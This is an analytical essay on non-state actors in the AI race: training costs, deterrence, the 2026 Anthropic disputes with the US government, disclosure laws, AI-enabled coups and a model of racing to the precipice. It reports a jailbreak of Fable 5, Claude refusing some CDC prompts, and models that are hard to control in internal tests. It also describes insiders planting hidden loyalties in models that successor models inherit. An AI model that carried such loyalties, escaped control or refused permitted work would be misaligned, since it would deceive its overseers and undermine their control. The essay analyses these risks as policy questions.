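# Rogue and Non-State Actors in the Race to Develop Advanced AI

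## Who the actors are and what building advanced AI takes

In an AI arms race, rivals hurry to build more capable artificial intelligence than one another, partly because each fears what the others would do with a lead. Writers on the subject usually mean a race to build either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across nearly all mental work, or superintelligence, which would far exceed them.

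Theorists developed most of their ideas about arms races during the Cold War, with governments in mind. A government's rivals know where to find it, can threaten things it values, and can sign treaties with it. AI fits these ideas poorly because private companies build the strongest systems. Companies are non-state actors, a term that covers any organisation, group or person outside government, including terrorist cells. Threats and treaties between governments affect a company only as far as its home government can control it, and they may not affect a terrorist cell at all.

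### States, companies and rogue groups

In *Beyond MAD?*, an early attempt to classify the contestants in a race for AGI, Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy (2018) distinguished state, corporate and rogue actors and worried about a different danger from each.

They expected states to race to be first, with governments cutting corners on safety, and the winner then to try to dominate everyone else. The MAD in their title stands for mutually assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. They doubted that it would keep the peace once states had AGI, even if people kept the AGI under control. A belligerent state could ask its AGI how best to wreck a rival's economy, or use it to spread code that disrupts power grids and communication networks. Nuclear retaliation is a clumsy response to such an attack, and the attacker may be hard to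 identify.

They worried that being first would be so commercially valuable that some companies would compromise on safety to get there. They cited the space shuttle Challenger, where NASA's managers and engineers held very different views of the risk of flying.

Rogue actors, in their sense, are individuals or groups "with no national or corporate agendas" who develop AI out of sight, either carelessly or with malicious intent. They pointed to terrorist groups that had turned shop-bought drones into weapons, and to WannaCry, ransomware that spread through computers worldwide in 2017. They believed WannaCry's makers were a poorly organised group and asked what would happen if hackers released an AGI the same way. The example now looks weak because the United States government blamed North Korea for WannaCry in December 2017. Such cases fit better under a wider definition of a rogue actor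 as one that no responsible government restrains. This definition includes terrorist and criminal groups, an outlaw state's hackers, and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) that have escaped human control.

Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy acknowledged that rogue groups might lack the resources to build AGI, but they thought this "far from clear" and considered it unwise to rely on any such obstacle. They did not estimate what resources would be needed. As part of their case that individuals could develop AI, they noted that Google and other companies had begun giving away their machine-learning software, but software turned out to be a small part of the cost.

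Companies have led the race, much as the two expected, and nobody has publicly identified a rogue group that trained a leading model. The two also feared homemade AI, but their passing remark that AGI would be much easier to reproduce than earlier disruptive technologies has held up better, because anyone can now download capable models that others paid to train.

### What goes into a frontier model

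A frontier model is one of the most capable models that exist at a given time. To make one, a developer needs chips, electricity, data, algorithms and skilled people. The model's weights, a very large set of numbers, start at more or less random values. During training, the model predicts the next word in a passage of text, and software compares the prediction with the real word and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The developer repeats this over a significant share of the text on the internet and then trains the model further on particular tasks.

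The processing power that all this uses is called compute, and engineers count it in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. A recent frontier training run takes around 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). If everyone on Earth did one operation a second, that would take about 400 million years.

The best-documented large training run is that of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry, estimated that the run took 246 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At a rental price of about $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $490 million. A second calculation, based on the depreciation of purchased chips plus the cost of power, gave the same figure. Both rely on vague public statements by xAI, so the true cost could differ considerably. Small operators cannot make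 up for having few chips by training for longer. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would finish the run in a little over three months, but 1,000 chips would take 28 years and a single eight-chip server would take about 3,500 years.

Grok 4's training run was still the largest known to Epoch AI in July 2026, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Larger runs have very probably begun since Grok 4 was trained. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, wrote in a prospectus quoted by Willison (2026) that it was training Grok 5 in May at its newer Colossus II data centre.

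The final training run is also the smaller part of the cost. Developers use far more compute on experiments, dead ends and models they never release. For the three companies with usable figures (OpenAI and the Chinese firms MiniMax and Z.ai), the final run took less than a quarter of research and development compute, according to Ostrovsky. If xAI divided its spending similarly, Grok 4 cost $2 billion or more to develop. Epoch AI examined whether newcomers can avoid much of this spending by learning from the leaders' published work, but the results were inconclusive. MiniMax devoted a larger share of its compute to final training, as one would expect of a follower, but Z.ai did not, and three companies are too few to show a pattern.

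An AI company's total spending can reach the scale of a major government project. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. That rate of almost $40 billion a year is about a third of the Manhattan Project's at its peak, when the project took 0.4% of American GDP, a share that Epoch AI converts to about $122 billion today. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reported from the company's share-offering documents that it intends to spend much more. Some of Anthropic's spending goes to a competitor, SpaceX, which it pays $1.25 billion a month to use the Colossus data centres under agreements described in SpaceX's prospectus.

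Money alone is not enough to secure the chips. Stanford HAI, an AI institute at Stanford University, notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. The specialised memory and the machines that print the circuits also come from a few suppliers. Ownership of the finished chips is much less concentrated. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Other firms, cloud providers and governments therefore hold many chips, although few of them have enough in one place to train a frontier model.

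Electricity is a small part of the cost of training a frontier model, but heavy power use is a strong clue that a training run is under way. Training Grok 4 consumed about 310 gigawatt-hours, which would cost between $25 million and $62 million at ordinary industrial prices. Over a little more than three months, that is a steady draw of about 125 megawatts. The power needed for a frontier run has roughly doubled every year.

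In an earlier study of frontier models, Epoch AI estimated that skilled staff made up 29–49% of development costs, hardware 47–67% and energy 2–6%. Skilled staff are also scarce. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that so few researchers can advance the frontier that a government would struggle to recruit the best of them into a secret programme unnoticed. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to frontier development, and he studies these bottlenecks because governments could use them as controls.

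Better algorithms weaken all of those controls. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability with less compute, and the estimates that Barnett collects range from a threefold to a sixtyfold saving each year. If chip prices stayed level, a $490 million training run would cost about $18 million after three years at the slow rate, or about $8 million after one year at the fast rate.

Meanwhile, the most expensive training run costs roughly ten times what it did when OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, according to figures gathered in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*. A run the size of GPT-4's is no longer exceptional. Lee (2025) calculates in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that by December 2025 the largest data centre could have completed more than twenty such runs in a month. Whether a small group can catch up therefore depends on its goal.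 A group that needs only a fixed level of ability, such as enough to help with a weapon, can wait for the price to fall, but one that wants to overtake the leading companies faces a price that has been climbing every year.

### Training a model and running one

Training produces a file of weights. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model, a process called inference. Barnett estimates that the weights of the top open-weight models, which anyone may download, take up around one terabyte, small enough to fit on a portable drive.

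Barnett writes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few, in a single cluster, to run. Memory is the main constraint on running it, because the chips have to hold the model's weights. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so a one-terabyte model needs thirteen of them, which fit in two ordinary servers. Newer chips hold more, so a single server of eight is enough.

Running a model takes far less compute than training it. Ostrovsky puts a typical chatbot reply at about 10<sup>14</sup> operations and training at 10<sup>26</sup>, so a model would have to answer a trillion prompts to use as much compute as its training did. A company with a billion users who each ask three questions a day reaches that total in about a year, which is why the large developers need enormous fleets of chips for inference too. A criminal gang running a model only for its own use does not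 need such a fleet.

Having more compute is still an advantage. Epoch AI estimated that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could support between 33 million and 171 million frontier-model agents at once. A state or a large company could put a sizeable share of those agents on one problem, while a group with two servers could run only a tiny fraction of them. Many recent models also do better when they spend longer reasoning about a question, which takes more compute for each answer. Barnett cautions that the sharp distinction between training and inference reflects how AI is built today and could blur.

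For now, the difference between training a model and copying it shapes every plan to control advanced AI. Other governments can hope to spot a training project that needs 100,000 chips. But once the weights exist, a government that deleted its copy might be unable to prove to a rival that no other copy remained. Barnett concludes that preventing the training of a dangerous model is far easier than containing one afterwards. Proposals for a compute threshold, a limit on the compute anyone may use in training, start from the same observation.

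### Deterrence and verification

Deterrence by punishment means discouraging an act by threatening harm in return. Under mutually assured destruction, the standard case, a government that launches its missiles first can expect to lose its own cities within hours. The threat works only if the victim can tell who attacked and can reach something the attacker values. Proposals for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) draw on this nuclear model. Under MAIM, states would sabotage a rival's AI project before it gave the rival dominance.

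Deterrence by denial means making an act so unlikely to succeed that it is not worth trying. Guards and locks around highly enriched uranium are a nuclear example. A terrorist group that cannot get the material cannot build the bomb, even if it does not care about retaliation. Denial also works against enemies whose identity and location are unknown, which makes it the more promising approach to rogue groups. However, a single leak can undo it, and model weights leak more easily than uranium.

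Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visit nuclear plants, measure the uranium and plutonium there, and compare the amounts with what the government has declared. AI has no such inspectorate, but the largest sites are hard to conceal. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* tracks construction through satellite images and building permits, and estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. Military sites are harder to verify, because a state may refuse to admit a rival's inspectors even when it has nothing to hide.

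The IAEA's methods also depend on a government that has signed an agreement and lets inspectors in. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy proposed a world agency with the power to halt unsafe AGI projects, and cited the IAEA's history as one to learn from. They thought that rogue projects would be "harder to monitor, but not impossible", and suggested that the agency use the intelligence services of its member states. However, satellites will not help much in finding a group that has only two servers in a rented room.

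How much a particular actor matters in the race comes down to four questions:

1. Can it train a frontier model, given what chips, power and people cost?
2. Can it obtain one that somebody else has trained, by downloading, copying or stealing it?
3. Can anyone deter it, either by threatening something it values or by keeping what it needs out of its reach?
4. Can anyone detect what it is doing early enough to act?

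## Private companies and the US government: the Anthropic disputes

The companies that can afford to train a frontier model are the easiest non-state actors for a government to find, because they have offices, named executives, bank accounts and data centres visible in satellite photographs. The United States should therefore have far more control over them than over a terrorist cell or a foreign hacking gang. Two disputes between the Trump administration and Anthropic in 2026 tested that control. In one, the Pentagon tried to make Anthropic drop two limits on the military's use of its Claude models. In the other, the Commerce Department ordered the company to keep its newest models away from foreigners, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone the same evening.

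### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. The terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine decides to kill without a person's approval. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California traced the history of these terms in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She noted that both limits were already in place when the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and when it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

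In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration has renamed the Department of War, asked for new terms allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance of citizens. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for such warfare, and that legislators had written the surveillance laws before AI changed what a government could learn about its citizens. He offered to help the department move to another supplier if it disagreed.

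Pentagon officials thought that a contractor should not decide which lawful operations the military could carry out. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time whenever it wanted an exception. An officer in the middle of an operation may not have time for that. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, sided with the Pentagon. In the institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling in Anthropic PBC*, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objected to a supplier of critical military AI keeping control over lawful uses of it.

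On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that the company was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. A day later Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the draft contract.

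Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. Lin's case concerned the older law, which Congress passed in 2010 to protect military computer systems from sabotage. On 27 August she ruled that the administration had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had punished the company without first giving it a chance to respond. She also found that the designation violated the 2010 law.

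Much of Lin's reasoning rested on what happens to a model after delivery. Michael had warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot see what users type, change the model or shut it down once Claude is running on the Pentagon's systems. Its two limits were written terms that it had no technical means to enforce. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before using it, and Lin saw no reason to believe that the company would sabotage its own product.

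The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), it ruled two to one on 25 September to uphold Claude's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain. The case depended on whether a supplier can be a supply-chain risk without intending harm. The act lists sabotage, malicious functions and data theft, and ends with anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a system. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority read "manipulate" in its neutral sense of skilful control, and so judged Anthropic's conduct regardless of its motives. CCIA, a technology trade association, had filed a brief on Anthropic's side. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, argued that Congress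 had meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She objected that the majority's reading would make a security risk of any contractor willing and able to enforce terms that the Pentagon finds too strict.

Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote for the majority, worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Lin's findings on remote access only partly address this concern. Even if a company cannot access a model after deployment, a model it trained to refuse certain requests will keep refusing them on anyone's computers. Something similar happened in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and Anthropic had to help the agency work around the problem. Such refusals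 are a reason to test a model carefully or buy a different one, but they are weaker grounds for labeling its maker a security risk.

The two rulings can both stand because they apply different laws. The 2010 law concerns an "adversary" who may "subvert" a system, which is harder to apply to a supplier with strict terms. But the judges disagreed on retaliation, which Lin found proven and the appeals court rejected. For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems, including those that contractors build for it. Lin's order bars the Pentagon from forbidding contractors all other dealings with Anthropic, and bars the agencies from carrying out Trump's ban.

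Neither case is over. The government was expected to appeal Lin's ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). In the other case, Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October for a rehearing, arguing that the panel had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would agree to rehear the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

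The designation failed as deterrence by punishment in Anthropic's case, since the company has kept both limits. Anthropic told the courts that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, which is a heavy penalty but one that a company with its budget could bear.

Hegseth's ban on all business with military contractors was the only measure in the dispute that could have stopped Anthropic from building models. Anthropic rents data centres from SpaceX, which launches satellites for the Pentagon. Under the ban as Hegseth announced it, SpaceX would have had to give up one of the two customers, and Anthropic cannot train models without data centres. Lin found that no law gave Hegseth the power to impose the ban, and she suspended it within about a month.

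The Pentagon also needed to win the dispute less than Hegseth's language suggested. He told Amodei that the department had "many other vendors to choose from", and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of the deadline. When several companies sell similar models, a government can avoid one company's conditions by buying from a rival, and each company knows that refusing may only hand the contract to someone else. But the government also depends on the companies. By April, according to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use Anthropic's new Mythos model despite the president's ban.

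### The June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with safeguards meant to block such uses. It gave Mythos 5, which lacks some of the safeguards, only to selected users.

Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the government directing it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign staff. Anthropic published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) the same day, and by late evening neither model was available to anyone.

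The government has never published the letter or its reasons. Officials told Anthropic that they had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The jailbreak came from researchers at Amazon, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic replied that it amounted to asking the model to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. The company said the flaws found in a demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but outsiders cannot judge who was right without the government's evidence.

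The legal basis also has to be inferred. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identified the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely source. Under that act, the Commerce Department can notify a company, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department does not make these letters public. It has often sent them to American chip firms about particular customers in China, but a letter covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented.

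Export controls apply inside the United States because American law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. To obey the letter and keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of everyone using the models. It could not find that out in an evening, partly because many users never log in to an Anthropic product. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for business customers, explains that other companies build the models into their own software, which sends requests from employees, contractors and automated agents. An American firm with one foreign programmer could break the rule without noticing. Anthropic therefore cut off all its customers, although the letter covered only foreigners.

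The order restricted much less of what went on inside the company. By Anthropic's account, it concerned access to two finished models. It barred foreign employees, but not American ones, from using them, which could have slowed some of the company's research. Anthropic mentioned no limit on training new models and no demand that it delete the weights, hand them over or store them differently. Keeping the weights on a server in the United States did not count as giving access, although sending them to a foreigner certainly would have.

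The department probably used export law, which leaves these gaps because it governs only what crosses a border or reaches a foreigner. The department would have very little to control at a company that employed only Americans and offered its model to nobody. The Defense Production Act might reach further, but Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use it, so no court has had to decide whether the Act could force an AI company to give up its terms.

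The Commerce Department withdrew the order on 30 June, after 18 days, and customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day. Anthropic had agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Axios noted in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) that outsiders could not tell what the company had changed to satisfy the department.

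### Mastery or improvisation

The June order may seem to show that a state can control its companies whenever it chooses. With a single letter, the Commerce Department made Anthropic, which investors had recently valued at $965 billion, withdraw its best product from what the company described as hundreds of millions of people. The department did not need a court or a public explanation. Anthropic thought the order was wrong but obeyed it. The effect also reached OpenAI, which that month, at the government's request, released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced Fable 5's return, he wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, as if the department had a general power to license AI.

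The government's actions can also be read less favorably. American officials had helped Anthropic test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but the government acted only after the public had the model. It used an export law to address a safety problem that would have been just as serious if only Americans had access. Earlier in June, the president had signed an executive order praising the removal of bureaucratic limits on AI developers. Just Security observed that without broader rules, the department may have little choice but to send one-off private letters, which leave the industry unsure what the threat is.

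The secrecy also made it hard to tell whether the order was a security measure or a reprisal. The Pentagon had reaffirmed its designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk only the week before (Miller, 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*). Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, wrote that he could not tell whether the order was a legal attack on Anthropic or an extreme case of national-security caution. Kahn (2026) collected his and other reactions in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. Some critics had little sympathy for Anthropic, including Peter Girnus, a security researcher, who thought the company had invited the order by advertising its models as dangerous.

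Unpredictable rules may also hurt the US in the race with China. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, expected the order to persuade Chinese-born researchers at American companies to go home. That is speculation, and 18 days was too short to test it. But the order showed foreign researchers, whose skills are scarce, that the government could lock them out of their own employer's models overnight.

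Both readings are right about different stages of a model's life. The government has shown that it can quickly stop a company from selling a model, with hardly any procedure. It has shown no comparable control over what a company trains or how the company uses an unreleased model. Anthropic has said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases under a clear law, but even a well-written law would apply only when a company tried to release a model.

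### What governments know about unreleased models

A government can't restrain an unreleased model unless it knows the model exists, and until recently the US government depended on companies to tell it. Anthropic, for example, briefed senior officials on Mythos before offering it to anyone outside the company. No procurement rule or export order required the briefing, and a company on worse terms with the government could have chosen not to disclose the model.

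American states have begun to require some disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, with the strictest requirements for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments they have made of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, including unreleased models. The law also protects whistleblowers.

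The clause gives the state regular but limited information about the company's internal work. The company makes the assessment, chooses the tests and writes the summary. It does not have to announce that it has begun a training run or let officials examine the model. Officials can learn from the summary what the company believes about its risks, but they can do little to check whether the company is right.

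New York's RAISE Act will shorten the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The fine for a first violation can be up to $1 million, about what Anthropic spends on compute in 15 minutes. The embarrassment of a public case and the evidence investigators could gather for one will probably put more pressure on companies than the fine.

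Illinois has gone furthest, with a law signed in July 2026 that requires large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that no other state had required one before. Outside auditors bring AI regulation a little closer to nuclear inspection. But the first audit is more than a year away, and annual audits are poorly suited to a field where a company can train and replace several models in a year.

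The delay matters because the gap between public and private models may already be large. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, published by Axios on 24 November 2026, reported that both companies hold models far more powerful than those they sell and have struggled to contain or control the stronger models in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the strongest ones could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

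This account is hard to check because it comes from insiders, and worried employees may be more willing than others to talk to a reporter. But the companies did little to contradict it in their replies. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

If companies start to keep their best models to themselves, the government's strongest power over them will become less effective, because a model without customers cannot be withdrawn from sale. The company can still use the model to write software, plan its business and design the next model, while rivals and foreign governments have to guess how far ahead it is. OpenAI recently proposed that companies agree on shared limits to their models' abilities, but compliance would also be hard to verify, because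 somebody would have to check models that nobody outside the company has seen.

### Could insiders use a company's AI to seize power?

So far the danger has come from a company that disagrees with its government or loses control of its product. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers another danger, in which people inside a company or a government use advanced AI to take control of a country. If company insiders succeeded, a previously law-abiding business would become a rogue actor that already had a frontier model and the chips to run it.

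They argue that an ordinary coup needs many helpers. Soldiers have to obey, and officials have to keep collecting taxes and running the ministries. If enough of them refuse, the coup fails, which is one reason coups in established democracies are rare. Once AI can do the work of soldiers and officials, the plotters may no longer need human cooperation.

A president, general or other official could exploit this by replacing staff with AI systems that obey him alone, and could present each replacement as an efficiency measure. The systems would not resign, leak or refuse an illegal order unless their makers had trained them to.

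A company's insiders would have to work in secret. An executive, or an engineer with enough access, could train a model to serve him while it appeared to serve its customers. If the company used that model to help build its successors, they could inherit the hidden loyalty. The armed forces might eventually buy the model and put it in charge of weapons without knowing whom it would obey in a crisis. Davidson and his co-authors point out that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening, so insiders would not need to corrupt every system.

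They could also keep the best model for themselves. A small group with sole use of an AI that surpasses human experts could set a vast number of copies to work on hacking, weapons design, propaganda and political strategy. This route requires only that a company have a far stronger model than anyone else and that few people control its use. Unlike the other two routes, it does not require the public or the army to adopt the model first, which is why unreleased models are directly relevant to the argument.

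The state can reach the machines that run a company's AI, since data centres need power lines and cooling, and police can enter them. This physical advantage matters most early on, when the state is also least likely to know that it needs to use it. In June the government got its way in one evening, but Anthropic knew about the order and chose to obey it. Officials cannot issue an order about a hidden loyalty that they have not noticed, and insiders who already had the means to resist might ignore one.

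Competition is another obstacle to such a plot. If several companies have models of similar strength, a government or a rival can use one company's AI to examine and oppose another's. The plotters would need a long lead or accomplices elsewhere. Davidson and his co-authors take this obstacle seriously, but they also expect AI to take over AI research, which might let a company a few months ahead quickly widen its lead. The strength of the whole argument depends heavily on this forecast. If progress stays roughly even, no company's insiders will have the overwhelming advantage needed to seize a country.

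A plot would also be hard to keep secret. Training a frontier model involves many people, and the Axios report shows that employees talk when they are frightened. A plotter would have to hide the work from colleagues whose job is to inspect training data and test models. Automation weakens this safeguard as well, since a company whose AI does most of the research needs fewer employees, leaving fewer people who might notice.

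A plot to seize power with AI could also fail for technical reasons. Companies still struggle to make models behave as intended, and a would-be dictator would have the same problem with much more at stake. His model might act against him, or a routine test might reveal its loyalty to him and expose the plot. This risk may deter a careful plotter, but it is less likely to deter a reckless one, whose failed attempt could still do great damage.

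Both sides of the Pentagon dispute can find support in this argument. The Pentagon feared that a supplier might tamper with the models inside its systems, and a hidden loyalty is an extreme version of that fear, although Lin found no evidence that Anthropic planned anything of the sort. Anthropic's two limits cover surveillance and killing without human approval, the uses that would most help a leader rule without anyone's consent. A government that can force every supplier to drop such limits removes one obstacle to a coup from above, although letting a company impose whatever limits it likes gives it unelected power over the armed forces.

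Davidson and his co-authors therefore want neither side to have sole control. They recommend that companies audit their models for hidden loyalties, that governments buy critical AI from several independent suppliers, and that companies share their strongest models with several outside parties so that no small group has exclusive access. If those parties receive the weights themselves, a spy or criminal could steal the model from any of them. Companies can reduce that risk by letting outsiders use the model on the company's own computers, but then company insiders can still switch the model off.

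## How an extra competitor changes the race

Competition between AI companies makes it harder for any one of them to seize power, but it also tempts each of them to take less care. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of the second effect. The model shows how much care a team will take when it is racing to build the first powerful AI, and how the danger changes when one more team joins.

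### Two teams, then three

Each team in the model has a capability, *c*, which is its skill at building AI. It chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works as intended with probability *s*, where *s* is the winning team's safety level, and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

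Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing to another. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, so it does not care who wins when enmity is 0 and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when enmity is 1.

Suppose team A has a capability of 0.8 and team B has 0.6, both know this, and enmity is 0.5. If both take every precaution, A wins with a score of −0.2 to B's −0.4, the AI is safe, and B gets a payoff of 0.5. B can do better by cutting its safety to just under 0.8, which lets it overtake A and gives it almost an 80% chance of a success worth 1. A would rather win than let that happen, so it reduces its own precautions, B reduces its precautions further, and so on.

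A and B stop cutting safety when A's has fallen to 0.4. To overtake A, B would have to go below 0.2, and winning would then be worth less than 0.2 to it on average. Letting A win is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to B, so B has no reason to cut further. A wins, as it would have if both had been careful, but with a 60% chance of disaster.

In general, when everyone's capability is known, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, which here is 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4. If the lead is at least as large as the enmity, the leader can choose complete safety.

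A third team matters if it changes the gap between the leader and its closest rival. If team C enters with a capability of 0.7, A's lead shrinks to 0.1, its safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If C enters with 0.5, nothing changes, because B is still A's closest rival. If C enters with 1.3, it is so far ahead of both that it can take every precaution and still win.

Armstrong and colleagues did not fix the capabilities by hand. They drew each one at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and averaged over the draws. A large *μ* means that skill mostly decides the race, while a small one means that a team can gain a lot by being reckless. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when *μ* is 1:

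| What each team knows | Enmity 0.5, two teams | Enmity 0.5, three teams | Enmity 1, two teams | Enmity 1, three teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 63% | 67% | 75% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 53% | 67% | 75% |

The first row comes from weighing a small cut in safety, *ε*. The cut raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But with *n* teams, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, in which case the cut only adds *ε* to the risk. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at complete safety if that figure exceeds 1. More teams therefore mean less safety, because each is less likely to have won without the cut.

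In the first and third rows, an extra team always adds danger unless every team already takes full precautions. In the middle row, where each team knows only its own capability, an extra team can reduce the danger if skill matters a great deal. With *μ* at 4 and enmity at 0.5, for example, adding a third team lowers the risk from 4.7% to 3.1%. This happens because teams in that row take more risks when their capability is low, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

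Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that learns it is weak sees taking risks as its best chance, and a leader that sees a rival close behind drops precautions it would otherwise have kept. When enmity is 1, teams that know only their own capability are at least as safe as teams that know everyone's, but when enmity and *μ* are both low, knowing everyone's can be safer, as the table shows.

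These results depend on strong assumptions. The race is run once and has one winner. Every precaution slows a team down, although in practice a more reliable AI system may also sell better. All teams are equally hostile to one another, none can copy another's work, and no government or contract can enforce a team's promises. Each team chooses only once, and its capabilities are fixed, so a team that is behind never catches up. The model is useful for showing what raises or lowers the danger, but its percentages are not forecasts. A newcomer close to the leader is dangerous, a distant one hardly matters, and the danger grows the more the leader fears losing to it.

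### DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a company based in Hangzhou, China, comes close to the extra team in the model. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 with funding from High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had co-founded. High-Flyer had bought thousands of Nvidia chips before the United States restricted their sale to China. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a language model that reasons through a problem in writing before answering, and let anyone download the weights. On tests of mathematics and programming, R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1, which had first appeared as a preview only four months earlier.

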